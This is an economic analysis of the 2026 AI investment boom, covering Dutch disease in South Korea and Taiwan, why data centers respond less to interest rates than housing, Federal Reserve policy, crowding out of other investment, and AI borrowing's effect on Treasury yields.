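The export income missing from the American case is going to the countries that make the hardware. Reilly applies the model to Taiwan, reasoning that any sudden, sharp inflow of foreign currency can cause Dutch disease. South Korea is receiving such an inflow. Its chip exports reached $56.4 billion in October 2026, almost half of all its exports and nearly 260% more than a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026). The Bank of Korea, the central bank, expects a current account surplus of $450 billion this year. Kim (2026) notes in *경상수지 흑자와 네덜란드병* ("Current account surplus and Dutch disease") that this is about 20% of GDP, twice the record share set in 1988.

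Much of this comes from higher prices, the kind of windfall the model starts from. In the example with 100 workers, the price of the booming sector's product triples. Samsung's average price for memory chips in the first half of 2026 was about 220% above its 2025 average, or slightly more than triple. According to Economist Korea, the Bank of Korea found that national income had grown 9.4 percentage points faster than output, the widest gap since records began in 1960. The bank gave higher export prices as the main reason.

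In July the Bank warned of a "semiconductor Dutch disease" if the boom persists, according to The Korea Times' *Chip-driven growth could fuel Dutch disease risks*. High wages and returns in the chip industry could draw workers and capital away from other industries and make them less competitive, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘나홀로 성장’ 반도체 쏠림에… 한국판 ‘네덜란드병’ 덮치나* (2026). The Bank had sounded less worried two months earlier, when Shin, speaking for the Bank, expected higher wages and investment to spread the benefits through the economy, according to The Korea Times' *BOK lifts 2026 growth forecast to 2.6% from 2%* (2026). But those higher wages would also hurt a Korean carmaker that had to match them.

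Other Korean exporters are doing badly. Li and Li (2026), in *韩国半导体热潮背后浮现“冷焦虑”*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, report that car exports fell 3.8% and machinery exports 1.5% in the first nine months of 2026. They also report other likely causes, including US tariffs and stronger Chinese competitors. There was little sign of a consumer spending boom, as private consumption fell 0.2% in the third quarter.

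The won hasn't risen either. It had lost 4% against the dollar by June despite a record trade surplus, according to the Financial Times' *Why South Korea’s won is falling despite a chip export earnings bonanza*. Cuello Franco (2026), in *South Korea’s won isn't being helped by the chip boom*, attributes this weakness to Koreans buying huge amounts of foreign securities, especially US shares. American companies pay Korea for memory chips, and Korean investors send much of the money back to buy American shares. These investors are among the foreign buyers who, in Slok's view, support the dollar. A weak won should help Korean carmakers abroad, so the exchange rate can't explain their falling exports.

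Taiwan's surplus is even larger relative to its economy. Stanford REAP's *The Ghost of Plaza* reports a trade surplus of 20% of GDP in 2025 that could reach 35% in 2026. The Economist has argued that Taiwan holds down its currency to avoid Dutch disease, and that this weakens purchasing power and raises house prices. Taiwan's central bank rejects this, saying that supply and demand set the exchange rate and that financial transactions affect it far more than trade does. An opinion article in Taiwan News nevertheless argues that Taiwan has Dutch disease, and lists among the symptoms a stronger Taiwan dollar and chipmakers drawing off graduates and capital.

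The Taipei Times (2025) objects that the term applies only to pure export industries such as natural resources, and that chipmaking has never been one. Corden and Neary set no such condition. Before the AI boom, the research firm TS Lombard (2022) argued that chips behave partly like a commodity, since buyers can to some degree swap one for another and world supply and demand set the price. This description fits Korea's standard memory chips better than Taiwan's advanced processors.

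The evidence on Taiwan's other industries is mixed. In Herald Business' *Interview with Wu Da-ren, professor at National Central University*, the economist says that less than a tenth of the workforce benefits from the chip boom. Wu also says that metals and petrochemicals are shrinking, but blames US tariffs. The central bank saw signs of recovery in traditional exports, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's central bank downplays unbalanced economic growth fears* (2026). The government is distributing some of the windfall, which is a direct spending effect. Tom's Hardware's *AI server boom funds $314 universal cash payout in Taiwan* puts the payouts at $7.4 billion in total, less than 1% of the $903 billion in exports it cites.

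The term therefore fits both countries better than it fits the United States, because they have the export windfall, though neither has clearly shown the other features of Dutch disease.

### Can Slok's usage be defended?

The best case for Slok's claim is that capital, like labor in the simplest version of the model, goes to the highest bidder. Corden and Neary's version with mobile capital allows for this. When demand for capital from data centers raises interest rates and a homebuilder drops a project as a result, the homebuilder has lost capital to the data centers, just as a factory loses workers to the gas industry. Angeloni similarly argues that higher long-term interest rates hurt other industries, as the strong guilder did in the Netherlands, and again make the economy less diversified.

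However, this makes the term very broad. A large government deficit at full employment also raises interest rates and reduces private investment. Economists have long called that crowding out, and Krugman uses the same term for what AI is doing. Dutch disease should hurt traded industries most and may help domestic ones, including construction, while crowding out hurts industries whose customers buy with borrowed money, including both of those in Slok's note.

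## Why do high interest rates slow housing but not data centers?

Most people borrow to buy a house, many borrow to buy a car, and hyperscalers increasingly borrow to build data centers. Higher interest rates raise the cost of all three. Slok claims that higher rates are hurting only housing and car sales. If he is right, data centers are different partly because their computer chips lose value so quickly that interest is a small part of what the chips cost.

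### The yearly cost of owning a chip or a house

Economists use the user cost of capital to measure what it costs to own something for a year. Suppose a company buys a chip, uses it for a year and sells it. It pays interest on the money it borrowed or, if it paid cash, gives up the interest that money could have earned. It also sells the chip for less than it paid because the chip has aged, although a general rise in chip prices would make up for some of that. The cost for the year is

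user cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation − expected price gain)

where depreciation is the share of its value that the asset loses to age each year. Buying makes sense only if a year's use is worth at least this much.

Suppose nobody expects prices to change, and the interest rate rises from 5% to 7%. For a $40,000 chip that loses 25% of its value a year, the yearly cost of interest and lost value rises from 30% of the price ($12,000) to 32% ($12,800), an increase of about 7%. For a $400,000 house that loses 2% a year, it rises from 7% ($28,000) to 9% ($36,000), an increase of about 29%.

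| Asset | Yearly loss of value | Yearly cost at 5% interest | Yearly cost at 7% interest | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 25% | 30% | 32% | 7% |
| Data center | 19.25% | 24.25% | 26.25% | 8% |
| Car | 15% | 20% | 22% | 10% |
| House | 2% | 7% | 9% | 29% |

The rates of loss are only illustrative. Chips make up three-quarters of the data center's cost, and the rest is a building that ages like a house. An office tower has no chips, so its yearly cost responds to interest rates more like a house's does. This helps explain the contrast Slok observed between office and data center construction after 2022, though remote work had also emptied many offices.

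By this measure, a car is more like a chip than like a house. Monthly payments show the same pattern. When the interest rate rises from 5% to 7%, the payment on a five-year, $40,000 car loan rises from about $755 to $792, or 5%. The payment on a 30-year, $400,000 mortgage rises from about $2,147 to $2,661, or 24%. Depreciation can therefore explain why high rates slow housing more than data centers, but it hardly explains why they would slow car sales more than data centers, so that difference has to come from the buyers.

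Expected price gains make housing even more sensitive to interest rates. If buyers expect house prices to rise 3% a year, higher rates raise the yearly cost of a house from 4% to 6% of its price, a 50% increase.

Production also swings more when an asset lasts longer. A hypothetical town has 100 houses and 100 chips, and each year it replaces the 2 houses and 25 chips that wear out. If higher rates make people want to own 1% fewer of each, builders put up 1 house that year instead of 2, a 50% drop, while chipmakers sell 24 chips instead of 25, a 4% drop.

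### Why hyperscalers keep spending

Hyperscalers also expect AI to earn far more than their borrowing costs. If a company thinks a $40,000 chip will bring in $20,000 a year after running costs, an extra $800 a year in interest won't stop it from buying the chip. A landlord who expects to collect 6% of a house's price in rent each year, after upkeep, makes money borrowing at 5% but loses money at 7%.

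The effect of higher rates depends on how many projects are close to breaking even. Even a very profitable company has some data centers it is unsure about, and higher rates should stop some of those. If executives became less confident about AI revenue, many more projects would be close to breaking even, and the same rise in rates would stop more of them.

Tech companies also keep building when rates are high because they fear falling behind rivals. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s most powerful economic lever is losing its edge*, writes that they see the AI boom as an existential moment they can't risk missing. A family can rent for another year and hope that mortgage rates fall, but a hyperscaler that waits a year may lose customers to a rival that kept building. If a company borrows $10 billion for a data center, two more percentage points of interest cost it $200 million a year. It might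 well pay that to avoid losing a market.

Until late 2025 the major AI companies paid for almost all their capital investment out of retained earnings, according to *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. In principle the user cost still applies when a company spends its own cash, since it could put the money in bonds instead. But the company doesn't have to persuade a bank or bond investors to back the project.

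Some financing is also already in place. A company that sold ten-year fixed-rate bonds last year pays the same interest whatever the Fed does next. According to Liberty Street Economics, companies have committed to hundreds of billions of dollars in future data center leases. They can't easily cancel these leases if rates rise. Spending in 2027 will partly reflect earlier decisions, so if September's rate increase does slow AI investment, the effect may take a while to appear.

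Large companies also borrow on better terms than households. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), from the June meeting, describe credit as generally easy for larger businesses but somewhat restrictive for many small businesses and households. The gap between companies' borrowing rates and the government's had narrowed slightly. A car buyer with a low credit score may not get a loan at all, which helps explain why high interest rates could hurt car sales more than cars' depreciation suggests.

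### AI companies now borrow heavily

Cash no longer protects these companies from high interest rates as it did. In the third quarter of 2025, the largest American tech firms as a group had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations. Liberty Street Economics reports that they raised more than $100 billion in new debt. They also used separate companies whose debts don't appear on the tech firms' balance sheets.

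*The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley projection of nearly $3 trillion in AI infrastructure investment worldwide through 2028. About half would have to come from outside financing. If interest rates were two percentage points higher, $1.5 trillion of debt would cost another $30 billion a year, which is only about 1% of the planned investment.

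Borrowing should make AI companies more sensitive to interest rates mainly because lenders can refuse to lend. In a November 5 issue of the Daily Spark, Slok wrote that companies with weak credit ratings have to replace their old low-rate loans at higher rates when those loans mature, and that they face serious trouble if nobody will refinance them. The richest hyperscalers are far from that position, but a small data center developer with one big tenant may not be. Klein noted in August, in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026), that AI spending had begun to worry shareholders and creditors.

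On October 20, Hoffman (2026) wrote in *The AI boom doesn’t answer to the Fed* that AI giants were still borrowing as rates rose. But a month later, Duprey (2026) warned in *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat* that higher borrowing costs could force AI companies to cut their capital spending.

Rising AI investment doesn't prove that hyperscalers ignore interest rates, because much of the boom took place while rates were falling. By May 2026 the Fed had cut the policy rate six times from its peak. The better evidence for Slok comes from 2022 and 2023, when the Fed raised rates quickly and data center construction kept growing. But demand for data centers jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies might have built even more at lower rates. The evidence shows that enthusiasm for AI outweighed the effect of higher rates, but it doesn't show that rates had no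 effect.

### One rate for two economies

The Fed can't set one interest rate for data centers and another for houses. Paul Donovan, chief economist of UBS Global Wealth Management, called AI-related demand "largely beyond the Fed's reach" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*). He thinks the Fed could offset AI demand and high oil prices only by pushing the parts of the economy that do respond to its rates close to recession. That means people with mortgages, car loans and credit card debt, and small businesses that borrow to pay their staff.

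A simplified example shows how much of this burden comes from AI's insensitivity to rates. Suppose houses, cars and other rate-sensitive purchases make up 8% of GDP and fall by 5% for each one-point rise in interest rates, while nothing else responds. If the AI boom adds demand for American goods and workers equal to 0.4% of GDP, the Fed has to raise rates by one point to offset all of it, and rate-sensitive purchases shrink by 5%.

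If AI spending were 3% of GDP and responded just as strongly, a one-point rise in interest rates would reduce it by 0.15% of GDP. But if three-quarters of the money goes to imports, as Furman assumes, demand for American output would fall by only about 0.04% of GDP. The Fed would still have to raise rates by about 0.9 points, and rate-sensitive purchases would shrink by 4.6% instead of 5%.

In this example, nearly all the harm to housing comes from the demand that AI adds. Making hyperscalers as sensitive to interest rates as homebuyers are would barely help housing, although it would help more if American factories made the equipment. The example leaves out world prices. If hyperscalers ordered fewer memory chips, those chips would become cheaper for American consumers wherever they were made, and the Fed would have less inflation to fight.

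### What the Fed did in 2026

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the policy rate, cut it to 3.5–3.75% in December 2025. It left the rate there until September 2026, while its members gradually moved from expecting cuts to expecting increases.

| Meeting | Policy rate afterwards | Vote | Dissents |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 28–29 | 3.5–3.75% | 8–4 | One member wanted a cut; three opposed hinting at future cuts |
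| June 16–17 | 3.5–3.75% | 12–0 | None |
| July 28–29 | 3.5–3.75% | 9–3 | Three wanted an increase |
| September 16 | 3.75–4% | Unanimous | None |
| October 27–28 | 3.75–4% | 10–2 | Two wanted an increase |

Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan dissented in both April and July (Federal Reserve, April 2026; Federal Reserve, July 2026). In June the committee dropped the wording that had suggested its next move would be a cut. Hammack dissented again in October, this time with Lisa Cook, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026).

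September's rate increase was the first since 2023. Irwin (2026), in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*, attributes it to inflation that had been above the Fed's 2% target for nearly six years and had picked up again after the Iran war raised energy prices. Prices had risen 3.7% in the year to July by the Fed's preferred measure, or 3.3% without food and energy. Inflation had fallen to 2.3% in April 2025, before President Trump's tariffs took effect, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Reserve hikes key rate for 1st time in 3 years* (2026).

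Investors had already raised long-term interest rates. In the week of the September meeting, the ten-year Treasury yield, which mortgage rates follow closely, reached 5% for the first time in three years. Diane Swonk, chief economist at KPMG, told the Associated Press that a higher policy rate could eventually lower long-term rates by convincing investors that inflation would fall. If so, a Fed increase could leave homebuyers better off than waiting would.

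AI was a secondary reason for higher rates. Lichtenberg reports that in the minutes of the October meeting, the "vast majority" of officials said high energy prices were still adding to inflation. "Many" said AI demand was straining supplies and raising the prices of consumer technology, and several saw price pressure spreading beyond the industries that data center construction directly affects.

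Fed officials didn't treat AI spending as fixed either. Most of those who voted to wait in October wanted more data first, including on whether AI investment would last and how financing conditions would change, according to 东方财富网's *美联储10月会议纪要：几乎所有官员认为仍需进一步加息* (2026), a Chinese report on the minutes. Almost all officials thought they would probably have to raise rates further. By November 18, traders saw a 96% chance of a quarter-point increase at the December 8–9 meeting and a 4% chance of a half-point increase.

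### Will AI productivity bring rates down?

Kevin Warsh became Fed chair on May 22, 2026. Before taking office, he argued that AI would let companies produce more at lower cost, and that this justified low interest rates, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates*. His model was Alan Greenspan, who as Fed chair in the mid-1990s resisted calls to raise rates because information technology seemed to be improving productivity faster than the official data showed. If Warsh is right, AI could eventually help homebuyers by bringing rates down.

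Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee objected in May that it matters whether people see a productivity boom coming. Few expected the 1990s boom in 1995, but by 1999 companies and investors were counting on it, and the Fed raised rates. Goolsbee thinks that when people spend in anticipation of productivity gains, they can overheat the economy before the gains arrive. In an example from Axios, an investor whose Nvidia shares have gone up buys a new boat, and the boatyard needs workers today, whether or not AI makes anyone more productive in five years.

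In a May 12 article described by Hoffman, former Treasury secretary Janet Yellen and economist Jared Bernstein likewise argued that Warsh was overlooking how AI was raising many prices in the meantime.

St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem gave the fullest version of this argument on May 28. *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem, 2026) compares AI to a "news shock", which raises demand now because people expect greater supply later. Musalem is optimistic about AI but thinks it is risky to count on its productivity gains. Economists at the St. Louis Fed estimated a 25% chance that the United States was in a period of high productivity growth in the first quarter. Output per hour grew at a rate of 0.8% that quarter, down from 1.6% in the previous one.

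Musalem's solution is to keep rates high enough to restrain demand now and lower them if the productivity gains arrive. If they do arrive, the Fed will have kept rates too high, but it could reverse that mistake fairly easily. If it kept rates low and the gains never came, high inflation could become entrenched and force much higher rates later, as happened after the 1970s.

Greenspan's example also supports Warsh less than it seems to. Musalem points out that the Fed kept the policy rate above 5% during that disinflation, more than 3 points above inflation. After the September increase, the rate was only about half a point above core inflation, which excludes food and energy. In June, several FOMC participants said they didn't consider the policy rate restrictive. Homebuyers face high rates mainly because long-term yields are high.

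Even if AI lowers inflation, interest rates might not fall. Klein argues that profitable new technology makes companies want to invest more, and that rates may have to rise to balance the demand for capital with the supply. Musalem argues that a temporary improvement in productivity growth mainly cuts costs and allows lower rates, but a lasting one makes people expect higher incomes for years, so they spend and invest more today. A very successful AI boom could therefore keep mortgages expensive.

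Gomes worries that the Fed will raise rates too much. If it had kept raising them in the mid-1990s, Gomes argues, the country might have lost part of the productivity boom without ever knowing. High rates today could likewise drive AI investment abroad permanently. This fear is hard to reconcile with Slok's claim that hyperscalers barely respond to interest rates. If they respond enough for Gomes's fear to be realistic, the Fed can cool the AI boom by raising rates.

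Warsh became more cautious after taking office as Fed chair. In June Warsh set up five task forces, including one on productivity and jobs, according to American Banker's *Federal Open Market Committee meeting*. In July Warsh described "a race" between AI's efficiency gains and the business spending that was driving up prices, and in September voted with the rest of the committee to raise rates. Warsh may still believe the long-term argument, but didn't think it justified holding rates down then.

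According to the minutes of the Fed's June meeting, officials said that AI spending "showed no signs of slowing". Most thought that unsustainably fast growth, driven partly by AI investment, could make inflation more persistent. Some expected productivity gains to lower inflation but thought they would take time. Most also discussed a scenario in which AI demand, the war or tariffs kept inflation high while the labor market stayed stable, and almost all of them said the Fed would then probably have to raise rates.

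New York Fed president John Williams was less worried about inflation persisting. In a speech on November 23, published as the New York Fed's *The Economic Mixdown*, he named AI demand as one of three causes of inflation, along with the Iran conflict and tariffs. But he said there was almost no evidence that AI would make inflation last longer, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which cited CNBC. He expected inflation to fall substantially in 2027 and reach 2% in 2028.

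Williams was closer to Slok on the divide between sectors. Duprey reports that Williams described a "two-track" economy, in which AI investment and wealthier households support growth while residential construction and investment in structures unrelated to AI have weakened. Williams is vice chair of the FOMC, and Sahm (2026), in *Work to Do*, considers his speeches a good guide to the views at the committee's center. Sahm took this speech as a signal that the Fed would raise rates in December. The Fed may therefore accept Slok's description of the economy and still raise rates, which would put more pressure on the sectors that have already weakened.

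### Would the policy rate have to reach 6.75%?

In early November Slok published an estimate that the Fed would have to raise its policy rate by about 2.75 points, from roughly 4% to 6.75% by the end of 2027, to bring consumer price inflation back to 2%. The estimate came from a model based on the past relationship between interest rates, GDP and inflation. In September, the median FOMC official expected one more increase in 2026, to about 4.1%, then no change in 2027, with inflation falling to 2.3% that year.

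Slok's figure deserves little weight as a forecast. The model uses only three variables, so it can't distinguish inflation caused by a war or a tariff from inflation caused by too much spending. The Fed has to reduce demand when the cause is too much spending, but it can wait for inflation from a war or a tariff to fade if people don't start to expect permanently higher inflation. Because the model treats the two alike, it may greatly overestimate the rate increase needed.

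Past data are also hard to interpret because the Fed raises rates when it sees inflation coming. High rates and high inflation often appear together as a result, which can make rate increases look less effective than they are. If AI has made the economy less sensitive to interest rates, as Slok believes, a model that relies on the past relationship would miss part of that change, making the estimate too low.

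The timing is also odd, because Slok has inflation reaching the target in the second quarter of 2027 but the policy rate rising until the end of that year. He doesn't explain why in his brief note. He also uses the consumer price index, which usually shows slightly higher inflation than the index the Fed targets, so 2% on that measure is a stricter goal.

With inflation at 2%, a policy rate of 6.75% would be almost 5 points above inflation, compared with the gap of just over 3 points that Musalem considers part of the successful policy of the 1990s. The Fed might still need to raise rates more than its officials projected in September. Bank of America analysts wrote in November that the Fed seemed to be "falling behind the curve", and Governor Christopher Waller said it should consider a half-point increase in December if inflation ran hot. Both statements support the direction of Slok's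 estimate but not an increase anywhere near as large.

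## How much other investment has AI spending displaced?

Economists gave very different answers in 2026. In August, Jessica Rindels and David Mericle of Goldman Sachs estimated that AI would displace about $50 billion of other activity in 2026. On October 6, three days before Slok's note, Paul Krugman wrote that data centers were crowding out investment throughout the rest of the economy, and called the effect "dramatic". The Minneapolis Fed reported in August that total private investment was about the same share of GDP as in 2018. Other investment has therefore fallen as a share of GDP by roughly as much as AI investment has risen, but that doesn't establish that AI spending caused the fall.

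### Tech investment rose and the rest fell

Crowding out depends on the economy being near full employment. When many people are out of work, a government deficit can raise private investment by strengthening the economy, which gives companies a reason to expand. Krugman therefore rejects the crowding-out warnings that politicians used to justify austerity after the 2008 financial crisis, but thinks the concern is legitimate now.

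Krugman's evidence begins with a chart by the financier Steve Rattner, which compares data center construction with the construction of housing, offices and factories. Buildings are only a fraction of AI spending, so Krugman also charted how much business investment in information processing equipment and software had changed as a share of GDP since the beginning of 2023, and did the same for all other investment. The tech share rose and the other share fell, whereas both rose in the 1990s tech boom.

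The difference depends on where the money comes from. In any country,

private investment = private saving − government deficit + net borrowing from abroad

Suppose private saving is 20% of GDP, the government deficit is 6% and the country borrows 4% from abroad, so private investment is 18%. If AI companies invest an extra 1.3% of GDP while saving, the deficit and foreign borrowing stay the same, other investment must fall by 1.3% of GDP. If foreigners lend an extra 1% of GDP, other investment falls by only 0.3%. Foreigners lent more in the 1990s, but Krugman sees no sign of a similar surge now. American households aren't providing the money either, since Horwich reports that their saving rate is near a historic low.

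Private investment is about $5.5 trillion a year. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that an opportunity as large as AI should lead a country to invest more in total, "but we have not done that in the aggregate". Housing investment has fallen as a share of GDP, and nonresidential construction has fallen by less. Furman put AI spending at 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. If total investment has stayed flat, other investment is roughly $400 billion a year lower as a result.

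That would be the amount displaced if AI had caused the entire decline, but much of the decline has other explanations. By early 2023, when Krugman's chart begins, the Fed had been raising interest rates for almost a year, and housing investment was already falling. Factory construction was unusually high because the Inflation Reduction Act and the CHIPS Act, both passed in 2022, subsidized new plants, and it later fell sharply. Other investment would therefore probably have declined even if nobody had built data centers. Horwich attributes the weakness in construction to high interest rates caused by inflation, and says only that data centers "could" be attracting funds that might otherwise go into housing.

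Krugman's categories also separate AI from other investment only roughly. The tech share includes office laptops and payroll software, which makes the AI boom look larger than it is. But data center buildings count as other investment, which hides part of the decline in the rest of that category.

### Goldman's estimate of $50 billion

Rindels and Mericle looked for displaced investment directly. According to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*, they expect AI investment of about $600 billion in 2026, or about 2% of GDP. They found three ways it displaces other activity. 中金在线's *高盛研报：AI总投资近6000亿美元，拉动美国GDP约0.1个百分点* (2026), a Chinese summary of their study, gives the assumptions behind each.

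Other technology spending is the largest category displaced, at about $30 billion. Goldman assumes that AI is gradually replacing a quarter of what the hyperscalers were investing in 2022, and that this displaced about $20 billion over the past year. The rest comes from their customers, who will spend about $60 billion more on AI services in 2026. Companies in a survey said they found two-thirds of the money for AI by cutting other expenses. Most of those cuts affect services that companies use to make their own products, and GDP doesn't count those services separately. Goldman therefore assumes that only about 20% of the $60 billion, or $12 billion, displaces spending that GDP would have counted.

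Goldman estimates that AI spending displaced slightly over $10 billion of other construction over the past year. AI-related construction grew by about $45 billion, and Goldman assumes that a quarter of that increase came at the expense of other projects. Builders have good reason to switch, since their gross margins on data centers are more than twice those on projects outside tech. In a few states, data centers account for at least half of all nonresidential construction. Nationally, though, Goldman found almost no significant tendency for other private nonresidential construction to fall when AI construction rose, so its assumption of a quarter may be too high.

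The third effect is on borrowing costs. Goldman used a model to estimate that a year of heavy AI bond sales raised market interest rates by about 0.05 percentage points, and that companies invested about $10 billion less as a result.

Goldman and Krugman interpret the decline in factory building in opposite ways. In Rattner's chart, the decline looks like a loss caused by data centers. Goldman thinks the subsidized projects were ending anyway and freed up builders for data centers, which is one reason it finds so little displacement. It expects more displacement in a year or two, when factory construction has returned to normal and fewer builders are idle. Goldman's explanation is more convincing, because the subsidies began before most of the AI boom and their effects were always going to fade.

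| Account | What it compares | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krugman | Tech and other investment as shares of GDP | Since early 2023 | Tech rose, the rest fell |
| Horwich | Total private investment as a share of GDP | Since 2018 | Roughly flat |
| Goldman Sachs | Estimated losses in tech, construction and credit | About one year | About $50 billion |

The two figures cover different periods, which explains part of the gap. Goldman estimates how much displacement one more year of the boom has added, while Krugman's chart covers the whole period since early 2023. But even three years at $50 billion a year would total only $150 billion, and AI spending grew more slowly in the earlier years.

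Several of Goldman's key figures are assumptions, but changing them doesn't close the gap either. If half of the new AI construction had displaced other projects, Goldman's estimate of displaced investment would rise by only about $11 billion. Doubling the estimate for all three effects would give $100 billion, a quarter of the displacement that the flat investment total would imply if AI were the only cause.

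Goldman's estimate for credit counts only the effect of bonds, and may have missed a more important effect from reduced share buybacks. Goldman notes that the hyperscalers paid for much of their AI investment by buying back fewer of their own shares, and treats this as a reason they didn't have to cut other spending. But a shareholder who would have received $1,000 from a buyback might have used it to buy a homebuilder's bonds. When the company puts that $1,000 into a data center instead, there is less money for other borrowers, even though no AI company has sold a bond.

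### A record year for AI debt

That estimate is also the most likely to be out of date, because AI companies borrowed much more after August and long-term interest rates rose sharply.

| Borrowers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI-related borrowers worldwide | $226 billion | $599 billion by late November |
| The five hyperscalers, in all currencies | – | $229 billion by October 8 |
| The five hyperscalers, in dollars | $121 billion | About $160 billion by the end of September |

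The worldwide totals come from 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026) and include loans and private debt as well as bonds. June was the busiest month, at $115 billion, and borrowers had raised $80 billion in November by the time the figures came out. A Federal Reserve measure with a different definition is higher, at over $680 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

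The hyperscalers have sold $228.8 billion of bonds so far in 2026, but sold no more than $50 billion in any year from 2018 to 2024, according to 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元，此前2018至2024年各年均未超过500亿美元* (2026). Amazon is this year's fourth-largest bond issuer worldwide, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy, according to Bloomberg data cited in 董's *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*. Cloud companies and data center developers account for about a third of this year's increase in global bond sales, according to the same data.

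The hyperscalers appear to have raised a sizable part of the money in other currencies, judging by the difference between their dollar bonds and their total. A pension fund in Frankfurt that buys Alphabet's euro bonds has less money to lend to European borrowers, so some of the displacement may be happening outside the United States.

Lenders have begun to charge AI companies more. Investment-grade bonds for some American data center projects yielded as much as 7.2% in October, and the cost of insuring Meta's and Oracle's debt against default jumped. Goldman found that companies outside AI were still borrowing at spreads (the extra interest they pay above Treasury yields) close to historic lows in August, according to 凤凰网's *事关AI支出激增影响，高盛：多头和空头都判断错了* (2026). In late November the spread on investment-grade bonds was still only about 0.7 percentage points, according to 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建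 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026).

If AI companies were outbidding other companies for bond investors' money, the spreads between those other companies' bond yields and Treasury yields should have widened. Because the spreads stayed narrow, most of this year's rise in ordinary companies' borrowing costs must have come from higher Treasury yields. AI could still be responsible if it pushed up Treasury yields.

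### What raised long-term interest rates in 2026?

The ten-year Treasury yield was about 4.09% toward the end of 2025, according to TodayOnChain. At the start of October 2026 it reached 5.34%, its highest since 2002, and the 30-year yield reached 5.69%, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). By December 1 the ten-year yield had eased to 4.98%, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). It was still about 0.9 percentage points higher than a year earlier.

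The rate on a 30-year fixed mortgage also rose, from about 6% just before the Iran war to almost 7.3% at the start of October. Krugman (2026) calculates in *Who Dropped the Bonds?* that the increase adds $431 a month to the payments on a $500,000 loan.

In that October 4 article, Krugman says the AI boom's demand for funds is probably the biggest source of the surge. He thinks the Iran war set off the surge by changing what investors expected from the Fed, and that some investors made it worse by selling bonds to pay down their own debts. He rejects two other explanations, fear of a US government default and fear of runaway inflation. A week earlier, Krugman (2026) was less sure, writing in *Booms, Bombs and Bonds* that analysts he respected gave quite different explanations and that he still had doubts.

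Bond prices support him on inflation. At the start of October, inflation-protected ten-year Treasury bonds yielded about 2.9%, and ordinary ones yielded only about 2.4 points more to cover inflation. But the Iran conflict could have raised yields without making investors expect lasting inflation, if they thought the Fed would raise rates to prevent it. The bond manager PIMCO holds a similar view, according to *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (Roytburg, 2026). It considers AI's effect overstated and mainly blames the conflict and investors' new belief that Warsh was willing to raise rates.

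Warsh partly blamed AI at his September press conference, saying "the competition for capital is real". He also mentioned stronger economic growth and the war. Roytburg points out that Warsh left out the federal deficit, the explanation most bond investors give.

Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, argues that the government deficit is the main cause of higher yields. He compares how much each sector of the economy saves and invests. During the tech boom around 2000, companies outside finance went from saving more than they invested to borrowing, and for a few years their borrowing was as large as the country's entire current account deficit. In the first quarter of 2026, these companies were still saving more than they invested, and the government was the big borrower.

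This is good evidence that the deficit keeps interest rates high, but weaker evidence about why they rose in 2026. Suppose companies used to save 3% of GDP more than they invested, and AI reduced that to 1%. They would still be net savers, but other borrowers would have 2% of GDP less to borrow, just as if the government had increased its deficit by that much. Brooks's data also end in March, before most of this year's AI borrowing and almost all of the rise in yields that Krugman was trying to explain.

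Yields have also risen in Europe and Japan. Brooks sees a trend that began several years ago across many rich countries, which deficits would explain better than an American investment boom would. But investors move money between countries, so heavy American borrowing can also raise yields abroad.

Strategists at the bank ING estimate that AI caused about one-fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, with inflation and deficits as the main causes. They attribute only about a quarter of AI's effect to companies selling more debt, and some 70% to investors expecting AI to make the economy more productive. If those shares apply to the whole rise from 4.09% to 5.34%, AI added 0.25 percentage points, of which debt sales account for about 0.06. That is close to Goldman's 0.05, although Goldman was writing before the autumn.

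The larger part of ING's estimate is harder to confirm. It depends on people spending more today because they expect to be richer, as in Musalem's argument, and McKay and his colleague Cristina Arellano doubt that AI has led many households to do this. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* reports that long-term yields have tended to fall around major releases of AI models, even though good news about productivity should have pushed them up. This counts against the idea that optimism about AI explains much of the rise, but it isn't decisive, since investors may have expected an even better model.

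The effect of debt sales is easier to study because companies announce bond deals on specific dates. Economists at the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, examined 14 bond issues by the five hyperscalers between January 2023 and October 2026. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that the ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 0.038 percentage points more on the days of these announcements than on other days. Most of the difference came from a higher term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds. Expected short-term rates hardly changed, which suggests that investors were reacting more to the supply of bonds than to the prospect of tighter Fed policy.

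The competition should be strongest in long-dated bonds. The hyperscalers' dollar debt this year had an average maturity of 16.5 years and was about one-fifth as large as the Treasury's sales of 10-, 20- and 30-year securities over the first three quarters.

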